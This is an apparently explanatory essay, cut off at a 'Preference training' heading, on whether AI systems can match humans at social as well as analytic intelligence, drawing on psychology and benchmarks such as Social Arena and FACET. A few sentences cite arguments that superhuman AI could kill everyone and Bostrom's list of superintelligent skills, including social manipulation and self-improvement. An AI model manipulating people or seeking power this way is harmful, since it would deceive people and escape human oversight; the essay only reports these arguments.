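# Whether AI Systems Could Match or Exceed Human Social as well as Analytic Intelligence

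## What social and analytic intelligence mean

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and deal with them effectively. Analytic intelligence is the ability to solve problems using reasoning and knowledge, as in mathematics, science and programming. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. It is an open question whether the same systems can also understand, persuade, negotiate with and lead people as well as the best humans do, for example when settling a dispute between two departments of a company.

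Suppose a software firm's sales department has promised a customer a new feature by March. The engineers say June, and their head has stopped answering messages from sales. A theorem has an exact statement, but nobody has written down exactly what this dispute is about. The head of engineering may mind the date less than having heard about it from the customer. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but a sensible compromise can fail because of who proposed it, or because it was proposed in front of the chief executive. The dispute is settled only if both sides accept a compromise and keep to it.

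### Thorndike's definition

The psychologist Edward Thorndike made the term "social intelligence" popular. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a 1920 article for *Harper's Monthly Magazine*, he argued that people have varying amounts of different intelligences. He thought it enough for ordinary purposes to consider three: mechanical intelligence (handling things such as a lathe or a boat), abstract intelligence (handling ideas and symbols) and social intelligence, which he defined as "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", that is, "to act wisely in human relations". His abstract intelligence is roughly the same as analytic intelligence.

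Thorndike wrote that someone notably intelligent in one respect will usually be above average in others, but that the correlation is far from perfect. The best mechanic in a factory, for example, may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. He expected more consistency within social intelligence. A successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. The confidence man is an odd fit with "act wisely", and his inclusion implies that social intelligence in this sense is a skill that people can use well or badly.

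In his 1920 article, Thorndike counted the study of general facts about people, as in history or sociology, as abstract intelligence, and reserved social intelligence for dealings with actual people. By this distinction, an AI system that has absorbed every textbook on mediation has so far shown only abstract intelligence about people. It could show social intelligence only by interacting with someone.

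Thorndike also doubted that a test could capture social intelligence. A tester might show a child photographs and ask which lady is worried, but he thought it doubtful that pictures could safely stand in for real situations. In his view, social intelligence needs human beings to respond to, time to adapt the responses, and "face, voice, gesture, and mien as tools". Psychologists built tests anyway. According to the handbook chapter *Social Intelligence* (2019), most research in the century after Thorndike treated social intelligence as an ability and took IQ as its model. The results were poor for a long time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, a researcher who had reviewed the history described the work up to the early 1960s as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with one "popular but ill-conceived test" from 1926. By 1960 most serious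 specialists in mental testing had dismissed the concept, and when AI systems appeared there was no settled measure of human social intelligence to compare them with.

### Four parts of social intelligence

"Understand and manage" already contains at least two abilities, and for comparing machines with people it helps to separate four.

The first is reading people, or working out what they believe, want and feel, and how they relate to each other. In the software firm, this means noticing that the quarrel about a date is partly about who gets consulted.

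The next step is choosing what to do, such as whether the mediator should see the two heads separately before bringing them together, and whether the chief executive should know. A good adviser can answer such questions in a memo without meeting the people concerned, and this part of social intelligence looks most like ordinary problem-solving.

Social intelligence also includes handling live interaction, where the other person may interrupt, go quiet or say something unexpected. People who give good advice can still do this badly. Many people, for example, can explain very well how to calm an angry colleague but are very bad at doing it.

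The fourth part is sustaining relationships over time. This means remembering and keeping promises, repairing the damage after a mistake, and sometimes passing up an advantage today because the other side will remember it next year. A mediator who gets an agreement by letting each side believe something slightly different has done well on the first three parts but badly on this one, and it may be months before anyone can tell.

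These parts overlap, since people read others partly by talking to them. But evidence about one part is weak evidence about the rest, and a written test with fixed answers can measure only the first two.

### Neighbouring terms from psychology

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, knows or intends. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* describes it as a specific capacity to understand that others have beliefs, desires and intentions different from one's own, and connects it with research on autism from the late twentieth century onwards. In the example, the head of engineering believes that sales never asked about the date, but sales asked a deputy, who forgot to pass the question on. A mediator with theory of mind keeps track of both the fact and the false belief, and expects the head of engineering to act on the belief. These inferences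 can also be nested. The head of sales may think that the head of engineering knows about the deputy, and so take the silence for spite. Theory of mind belongs to the reading part of social intelligence, and someone can be good at it and still handle people clumsily.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions, both one's own and other people's. These are the four branches of the ability model, which the psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey developed in the 1990s. Perceiving emotions includes hearing resentment in a clipped reply. Using them means letting them help one think, for instance by waiting for a sober mood to check a contract for errors. Understanding them means knowing how they arise and change, such as how irritation at being bypassed can harden into contempt if it happens again. Managing them means responding to them well, including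 to one's own temper. The model treats these abilities as skills that vary between people, which allowed psychologists to write tests with scored answers. Some other accounts also include personality traits such as optimism.

Emotional intelligence overlaps with much of social intelligence, but not all of it. Much of what a mediator has to know, such as who has the authority to move a deadline, has little to do with feelings. Emotional intelligence also includes managing one's own emotions, which has no agreed meaning for a machine. The closest thing an observer can check is whether the machine's replies stay useful when somebody insults it.

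People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this pattern across many people. The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, after comparing children's school performance with how well they could distinguish things such as musical pitches. Statistical evidence is needed to tell whether social ability is part of the pattern, and the pattern may not carry over from humans to machines.

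### Language models and agents

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is an AI system that produces text. Developers first train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to be useful. Claude, made by Anthropic, is one example. A language model works from the text it is given, so it has no record of last month's conversation unless someone stores one and includes it in that text. An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The model writes out an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next action. An agent could try to read the sales contract, write to both department heads, wait for their answers and propose a meeting, though it may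 or may not do this well.

### What "match or exceed" can mean

A claim that AI matches humans at something social is incomplete unless it specifies which humans: average people, trained professionals such as mediators or therapists, or the best there are. The differences between these groups can be large, and studies often recruit whoever is available. The medium (text, voice, or face to face) and the duration (one conversation or years of them) also matter. Text removes most of the tools on Thorndike's list for both humans and machines, so a human expert who relies on presence and timing is at a disadvantage in a typed comparison. Three groups, three media, and two durations give eighteen different claims, ranging from "writes a kinder message than the average person" to "leads a team, in the room, for years, as well as the best leaders alive". Evidence for the first of these provides very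 little support for the last.

The choice of standard changes how an AI system is judged, even on tasks that don't involve anyone's feelings. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The best models available can still fall short of a competent colleague in a particular job.

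The standard of the best human is fairly easy to apply in mathematics, because there are famous problems that generations of the best mathematicians failed to solve. It is harder to apply to disputes between departments, because there is no agreed list of disputes that the best mediators could not settle, and nobody can run the same dispute twice with a different mediator.

Social skill is also distinct from social standing, which is the weight that a person's position, reputation or humanity adds to their words. If the founder of the firm tells the two heads to let it go, they may well do so, but they would respond differently to a new trainee who said the same thing. Regardless of its skill, an AI mediator might be less effective because the heads know that no human being has given up an afternoon for them, or more effective because it has no friends in either department.

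An AI system's standing with people makes its social skill hard to compare with a human's. If people know they are talking to a machine and respond less warmly, the result reflects both its skill and its standing. If they don't know, the result comes closer to measuring skill alone, but an honest organisation would have trouble reproducing those conditions. Standing can also change without any change in ability, as when a company gives a system the power to approve budgets.

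### Analytic ability in December 2026

AI's analytic abilities have advanced very fast. Anthropic's August post *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and knowing that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Claude did not succeed, but an unreleased research version improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. A little over three months later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a full proof.

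Few people expected a solution so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem (a group of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, including this one) would be solved by the end of the year.

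Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the people who maintain and use Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have formal guarantees of their own: taking set theory for granted, no incorrect proof can get past them.

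Nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude, or even follow the argument. Williams notes that the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell what new ideas it contains. A proof can still be correct in that state, but a settlement that neither department understands would be useless. The comparison with humans is also not quite complete, because mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

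For longer practical work, the usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. In METR's original plot, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest evaluations of public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. A long 50% horizon does not make a model reliable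 at tasks of that length, since the model is expected to fail half the time.

The same proportional increase on this scale can be much harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because the finding concerns only short tasks, it mainly affects how to interpret early progress.

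A more serious limit is that the fast gains are on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR also gave models work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reports two of the results. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are analytic by any ordinary definition and neither requires dealing with people, so models' abilities are uneven even within analytic intelligence, and the weakness begins roughly where a computer can no longer check the answer. Williams raises a similar possibility about the Riemann proof, that this kind of ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Most social tasks are also hard to check; for example,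 it may not be clear whether the two departments have made peace until the next deadline.

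## Whether one general ability covers both

If proving theorems and calming an angry colleague draw on the same ability, AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to expect progress in dealing with people too. A system could keep solving famous problems and remain a poor mediator if the abilities are separate. The dispute is partly about words, because some people use "intelligence" for everything a clever brain does and others use it for what IQ tests measure. The rest is a factual question that researchers have begun to test on AI models.

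### The argument for one ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, count charisma as part of intelligence. *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, a companion page to the book, answers the common objection that intelligence can't be all that powerful because charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars run the world and nerds don't. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the observation, but by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's power to move a crowd as much as engineering. Charisma, they write, "isn’t a substance produced by your kidneys". It comes from processes in the brain, some of them unconscious, just as book smarts do.

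If social skill is a kind of information processing, a machine could have it in principle. But a machine could still have social skill without analytic skill, or analytic skill without social skill. Recognising faces and doing long division both happen in the brain, yet a stroke can take away the first and leave the second. Whether an AI would have both skills also depends partly on how "artificial intelligence" is defined. If the definition requires both, a system that proves theorems but can't run a meeting counts as an unfinished AI rather than as evidence that an AI can lack social skill.

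The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more practical form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six tasks at which a superintelligence would excel: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, economic production and improving its own intelligence. A system that is good enough at improving itself can work on whichever of the others it lacks. This would be possible even if proving theorems and persuading people relied on different mechanisms, but the system would need some way to tell whether its social skill was improving, which is harder to arrange than checking a proof.

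The third piece of evidence is the positive correlation among mental tests, which Spearman summarised as g. This correlation extends to at least some social tests. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person feels. Baker and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2014 and found that people with higher intelligence scores did somewhat better on this test.

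Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about mice concerns a gap between species, while these correlations describe differences among people, so they bear on it less directly than they seem to. Nearly all adults can count and hold a conversation, and no mouse can do either. That would be true even if people who count well were no better than others at conversation.

### Arguments for separate abilities

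One argument that social and analytic intelligence are separate comes from evolution. The psychologist Robin Dunbar reported in the early 1990s that primate species with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. According to his social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains because they needed to keep track of allies and rivals. If so, people may have specialised abilities for social life that a theorem prover would not need. The premise is disputed. DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The hypothesis can also support the opposite conclusion, because it implies that people do algebra with brains that grew large for social reasons.

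A related argument extends Moravec's paradox to social skills. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained this by noting that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Reading a face or a tone of voice is also an old ability, so one might expect machines to learn it late. But Moravec was writing about robots and hand-written programs. A language model learns from text in which people have already described many quarrels and apologies, so it doesn't have to repeat the evolution that produced human social skills. The argument seems stronger for presence and timing in face-to-face conversation, which text records poorly, than for advice about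 what to write to an offended colleague.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger object to the whole comparison, describing human intelligence as "social, embodied and collective". Scientists depend on shared methods, peer review and a language that nobody invented alone, and children learn through touch, imitation and shared attention before they reason abstractly. Language models learn statistical patterns from text, and roughly 80% of online content is in ten languages. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger therefore consider it a category error to compare a model with one person in an exam.

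The collective part has some experimental support. *Some people reliably make any team they join perform better than expected* (Brown, 2026) describes a 2010 experiment in which Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. Groups that were good at one kind of task were usually good at the others, but the members' own intelligence predicted this group ability only moderately well. Groups did better if their members scored well on the eyes test and if a few people didn't do all the talking.

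The implications for AI are less clear. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. But an agent that writes to two department heads, waits for their answers and changes its proposal is doing something that looks a lot like negotiating meaning, even if it lacks awareness. Employers also compare individuals. A company choosing a mediator can ask which candidate does better inside the same collective. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's argument gives more support to the claim that a high exam score doesn't predict this social skill than to the claim that no machine could have it.

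In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) distinguishes intelligence from power. He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means handling abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training AI on tasks such as coding is only weakly connected with that. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The LessWrong post *Intelligence as privilege escalation* makes a similar distinction. It mostly accepts that charm is a form of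 social intelligence, but it separates what makes an individual powerful among markets and governments from what makes the species powerful.

Much of what Patel describes is social standing, and a person with modest social skill can have plenty of it. His argument is therefore weaker against the claim that one system could have both social and analytic skill than against the claim that such a system would end up in charge. He says that a digital mind could embody whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. A reader replying to him went further and imagined an AI with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, running as thousands of cooperating copies.

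### The team experiments

In *Team Players* (2021), the economists Ben Weidmann and David Deming tested whether some people improve their teams by more than their own skill at the task would predict. It is the human experiment most often cited as evidence that social and analytic ability are separate. Participants first worked alone on three tasks: finding the highest point of an unknown mathematical function by guessing inputs; memorising words, pictures and stories; and solving pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups of three to do new versions of the same tasks face to face, and reshuffled the groups so that each person worked in up to four. The final sample had 255 people and 343 groups.

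For each group, Weidmann and Deming predicted a score from the members' individual results and subtracted it from the actual score. They averaged these differences across all the groups a person had joined and called the result the person's team player index. A good result in one group could be luck or chemistry, but a person whose groups keep scoring above their predictions is probably contributing something. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) in the index corresponded to an increase of 0.13 standard deviations in group performance, about 65% as much as for individual skill at the task.

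The index correlated 0.156 with the eyes test and only 0.045 with IQ. It had no detectable relation to personality, education or gender. These results are the basis for the popular summary that skill at reading emotions, rather than IQ, distinguishes good team players.

The summary leaves out how the subtraction works. One of the three tasks used the same pattern puzzles as the IQ measure, so subtracting task skill removes much of IQ's contribution before the correlation is computed. Without the subtraction, a person's total effect on the group correlated 0.374 with IQ and 0.300 with the eyes test. People with higher IQs did help their teams, mostly by being good at the tasks. With 255 people, each correlation has a margin of roughly plus or minus 0.12, so the ranges around 0.156 and 0.045 overlap.

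Some of the results hold up. In most groups, members split up the memory task so that each looked at different material and could not help the others recall it. People still remembered more when their teammates scored high on the eyes test, perhaps because they tried harder. On a fourth task, a code-breaking puzzle that 85 groups attempted, a social skills measure combining the index and the eyes test predicted performance about as well as IQ did (0.214 against 0.217). Each measure improved on the other's prediction, but together they explained only about 7% of the differences between groups. Brown reports that Weidmann has called the eyes test "very first-generation tech". The experiment is decent evidence that social skill is partly distinct from IQ in people, but weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

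### The one-factor model

"Partly distinct" has an exact meaning in statistics. The simplest way of writing it is the one-factor model:

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g is the general factor, the loading is how strongly a test depends on g, and the specific part is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If all scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

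Suppose an analytic test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, g, and a social test has a loading of 0.5. The correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for, which is 81% for the analytic test and 25% for the social test. With these loadings, a believer in one general ability would be right that the same factor contributes to both tests, but a sceptic would also be right that three quarters of the variation in social scores comes from something else.

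The model's solid positive correlation is also compatible with a type familiar from universities, the brilliant person who is hopeless with people. People who score two standard deviations above average on the analytic test, roughly the top 2%, have social scores that average 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 standard deviations above the population's. But their individual social scores spread around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.89, so if scores follow a bell curve, about one in six of them is below average socially.

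Two tests are not enough to work out the loadings, because a correlation of 0.45 could come from loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 or from two loadings of about 0.67. Three tests give three correlations, and the square of the first test's loading equals its correlation with the second test times its correlation with the third, divided by the correlation between the second and third. Factor analysis extends this to many tests and checks whether one factor is enough.

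Even a clear general factor in test scores would not prove that a single general ability produces it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such a factor can appear without one, if each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them.

### Elo ratings

To apply this to AI models, researchers need a number for social skill, and most conversation has no answer key. Many of them let models compete instead. Two models respond to the same situation, a judge picks the better response, and an Elo rating turns the results into scores. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the method for chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected result for A is

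E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The expected result is 0.5 for equal ratings, 0.64 for a lead of 100 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. After each contest, the program changes A's rating by K × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is A's actual result, E_A is A's expected result and K is a constant that sets how large the changes are. Beating a stronger opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weaker one.

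Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. So a rating from a contest among AI models can't show whether any of them matches a human, unless humans compete too. The method also assumes that one number per contestant is enough to predict the results. If one model writes better for grieving people and another for angry people, the winner depends on who the reader is, which a single rating can't show.

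### Social Arena

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 human judgements of this kind, comparing 15 language models on 5,702 social scenarios. Recruiting and training the judges cost $132,400. In one scenario, two former colleagues meet in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department faces restructuring and Jamie has been answering emails at 2 a.m. The model, playing Alex, first writes what Alex thinks about both people's feelings, intentions and beliefs, then writes Alex's next line in one to three sentences.

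At least three judges compared each pair of responses, choosing A, B, "both good" or "both poor". All three agreed in 39% of cases, compared with 6% expected from random guessing, and all three disagreed in 8%. That level of agreement is respectable for such a subjective matter, but about half the cases were decided by a two-to-one vote.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8, took the top three places with similar ratings. Wang and colleagues found that some models were far behind others here despite performing about as well on science, coding and agent benchmarks, and they cite Qwen3.5 against Qwen3-Max and GLM-5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They infer that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", meaning the two are mostly uncorrelated.

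The inference doesn't hold up well. Wang and colleagues don't report a correlation between social and problem-solving scores, and the pairs of models they name can't substitute for one. Comparing two models chosen for their equal analytic scores can show only that the correlation is less than perfect, not whether social scores rise with analytic ones. At the correlation of 0.45 from the worked example, the social scores of two such models would differ by about 1.0 standard deviation on average, compared with 1.13 for two models picked at random. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap would be half a standard deviation.

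However, three smaller models, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Olmo 3.1 32B Think, came near the bottom of the leaderboard. Small models are usually weaker at mathematics and coding too, as one would expect if a general ability contributed to both social and analytic performance. Comparing only the strongest models tends to hide such an ability, just as height seems to matter little for success in a professional basketball league, where everyone is tall.

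Wang and colleagues' data are more informative about divisions within social skill. Conflict, friendship, family and romance each gave a fairly stable ranking of the models, but these rankings correlated only weakly with one another. The judges also complained more about what the models did than about what they understood. Models often noticed the tension between two characters but did nothing that would ease it. If skill in conflict and skill in romance are only loosely related, the measured correlation between social and analytic intelligence depends on which social situations the test includes.

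The ranking is based on single-turn responses, so it can't measure whether a model keeps a relationship going. It could also favour Alibaba's models, because the scenarios came from Alibaba's Qwen and most of the researchers work there, although Qwen3.5 did poorly. Length, a common source of bias in such contests, seems not to have mattered, since the longer response won 51% of comparisons.

### FACET

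The benchmark FACET divides social skill more deliberately. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, wrote its 480 items in English and Chinese with help from psychologists and psychotherapists. Of these, 300 have fixed answers. A model might have to choose the emotion behind a remark from 62 categories, or pick the most suitable reply to an awkward question. In one item, a wife catches her husband deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and the ex-girlfriend are chatting so happily, and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The right answer is dissatisfaction or anger, which is difficult to identify because she states neither.

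In the other items, the model replies to someone in distress, and an AI judge compares the replies to produce Elo ratings. Lv and colleagues obtained the following results for the nine models.

| Model | Fixed answers, Chinese (%) | Dialogue Elo, Chinese | Fixed answers, English (%) | Dialogue Elo, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 1088 | 57.4 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 825 | 53.8 | 949 |
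| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 994 | 53.4 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5 | 975 | 47.1 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9 | 1054 | 44.0 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2 | 1252 | 49.7 | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 1214 | 46.9 | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1 | 996 | 39.8 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 997 | 43.7 | 1150 |

GPT-5 came second on the fixed-answer items in both languages, but last in Chinese dialogue and second to last in English. Kimi K2 was among the weaker models at naming emotions but came first in English dialogue. In one case, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply mentioned the reminder and named the hurt it caused. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

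Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in these models is fragmented. The table does show a split between naming the emotion in a remark and replying well, but both skills are social, since the first is part of reading people and the second is part of handling interaction. Models with strong general reasoning tend to do well on the fixed-answer half of FACET, but this is only indirect evidence that one general ability covers both social and analytic intelligence, because FACET doesn't test mathematics.

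The sample is also very small, with only nine models. The correlation between fixed-answer scores and dialogue ratings is about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.5 in Chinese and from about −0.7 to 0.6 in English, so both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.45. Removing GPT-5 alone changes the Chinese correlation from −0.25 to 0.07.

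The ratings don't fit all the contests they are based on either. In Chinese, Kimi K2 is rated 389 points above GPT-5, so the Elo formula gives GPT-5 an expected score of about 10% against it. GPT-5 won 12% of their contests that didn't end in a draw. Against Doubao, the formula gives GPT-5 8%, but it won 35%. A single rating per model evidently misses some of the differences in how a model does against particular opponents.

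### Style and ability

GPT-5's low rank in dialogue may owe more to how it writes than to what it can work out. Its English results vary widely by dimension. It came second for emotion regulation, which covers finding a way of coping that fits the person's situation, but last for matching the person's tone and for sounding natural. It seems to offer useful help in an off-putting style. The scoring rules made that style count against it more. English replies of more than 300 words needed a clear advantage to be rated equal, and the judge had instructions to penalise lists and formal structure in emotional conversations.

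This can reasonably be counted as a lack of social skill, since someone who has just described a miserable anniversary probably doesn't want bullet points, and a socially skilled person would know that. But a habit of writing long structured answers is easier to change than an inability to notice hurt, because a user or developer can ask for three plain sentences. Social Arena in effect did this by limiting every model to a short reply, and GPT-5.1, the next version of GPT-5, finished in the top three. That result fits the idea that FACET penalised a habit rather than an inability to notice hurt, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks used different judges, tasks and model versions.

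The judge is another possible source of error. Lv and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. They chose it after comparing several candidates' judgements with those of professional counsellors, and they hid the models' names and swapped the order of the replies. Gemini came third in Chinese dialogue and seventh in English, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much. Still, Wang and colleagues give a reason to distrust AI judges in general. On 152 of their own cases, four newer models agreed with the experts' verdict 43–45% of the time, against 84% for an ordinary human judge and 25% for random guessing. None of the four judged FACET, and the task was different. But if an AI judge is that unreliable on social matters, a low rating may partly reflect a difference in which replies the two models favour.

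The differences between languages are harder to explain by the judge's bias toward short replies. Doubao, a Chinese model, came first in Chinese dialogue and fifth in English. Lv and colleagues attribute such shifts to the language and culture in each model's training. This seems to fit the view of Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, who expect language to carry ways of dealing with people that a narrow selection of text will miss. Arithmetic changes much less from one language to another, which is some evidence that social skill has a specific component that analytic tests don't measure.

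### General factors among AI models

A better test would score many models on many tasks, both analytic and social, and factor-analyse the results. Researchers have done this for analytic tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and quantitative skill. They found positive correlations throughout and a strong general factor, as in humans. Burnell and colleagues (2023), using 29 models and 27 tasks, thought three factors fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. So the number of factors depends on the models and the tasks, as it does in research on people. An analysis would have to include open conversation with human judges, in several kinds of situation, to show how strongly social skill loads on a general factor.

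A general factor among AI models also needs a different interpretation from one among people. Many of the 591 models were adapted from the same few base models, and models with a shared base tend to have similar strengths. Differences between unrelated models depend a great deal on how much their developers spend on computing and data. Spending ten times as much improves most of a model's scores at once. That would produce a general factor even if mathematics and conversation shared no mechanism inside the model, and the factor would shrink if developers began to spend the money on one ability and neglect the other.

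## How training gives a model social skill

Developers train a language model in stages and decide at each stage what to reward. The model first learns to predict human text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, adjust it towards the answers that judges prefer, and let it practise on tasks that a program can score. Social skill can come from any of these stages. This last stage has driven much of the progress in mathematics and code, but it is the hardest stage to apply to social interaction.

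### Learning from dialogue

The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge collection of text. At each word (strictly each token, which may be only part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. For example, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92 when p rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

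In stories and dialogue, a model can often lower its loss by tracking what people believe and feel. Suppose Maya puts a contract in a drawer and leaves the room, and Tom moves it to the safe. The story continues, "Maya comes back for the contract and opens the..." A model that tracks only where the contract is will favour "safe", while one that also tracks what Maya has seen will favour "drawer" and, over many such stories, have the lower loss. Nobody has to label the text with beliefs or feelings, because what people say and do next already depends on them.

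But the loss rewards predicting a tactless manager just as much as predicting a tactful one, so pre-training teaches a wide range of social behaviour without favouring the good kind. Text also records the consequences of that behaviour unevenly. A novel usually includes how a quarrel ended, but an email archive may contain an apology and nothing about what happened afterwards.

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) studied when belief tracking appears during training. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data and saved copies of the model throughout training. Their test had 192 versions of twelve stories like Maya's, none of which were in the training data. OLMo 2 mastered English grammar almost immediately, but it needed about an eighth of its pre-training data before it beat chance on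 false beliefs, and its scores kept fluctuating after that.

### Belief tracking inside models

The ability was also uneven. At the end of pre-training, the version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was tested on stories whose last sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is. It chose the right place 94% of the time when she had missed the move, but only 19% of the time when she had watched it. The model seems to have learned that "thinks" signals a mistake, and it applied that pattern even where the story ruled it out. The pattern partly reflects how English is used, because someone who knows that Bo went to the store would not usually say that Alex "thinks" he did.

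To test this explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared a smaller OLMo 2 model's internal activity on pairs of stories with and without the word "thinks". Adding the difference to the model's activity on stories without the word improved its answers about false beliefs, and subtracting it improved its answers about true ones. Some of what looks like belief tracking is therefore a response to one verb. Humans show a milder form of the same effect. Across 17 open models, training to follow instructions reduced the effect of the wording, but training for step-by-step reasoning increased it, so training that improves a model's mathematics can also make its reading of people less dependable.

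Models may use the same machinery to understand people's beliefs and implied meaning, as when a host says it's getting late to hint that guests should leave. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, found a correlation of 0.68 between the two skills across 48 open models. Scores on belief tests also predicted scores on implied meaning better than scores on grammar and basic inference did.

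They then used a method from brain imaging to find units in 20 of the models that responded differently to stories about beliefs and to similar stories without them, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero. Accuracy fell on tests of both beliefs and implied meaning, and it fell further than when they zeroed the same number of unresponsive units.

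This is decent evidence that the two skills share parts, though the extra damage was small and came mainly from three of the eight ways of choosing units. Switching the units off also hurt performance on a test of tracking objects, which requires no reasoning about minds. Some of the shared parts may therefore keep track of information in general, as one would expect if social and analytic skill partly rest on the same ability.

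### Preference training

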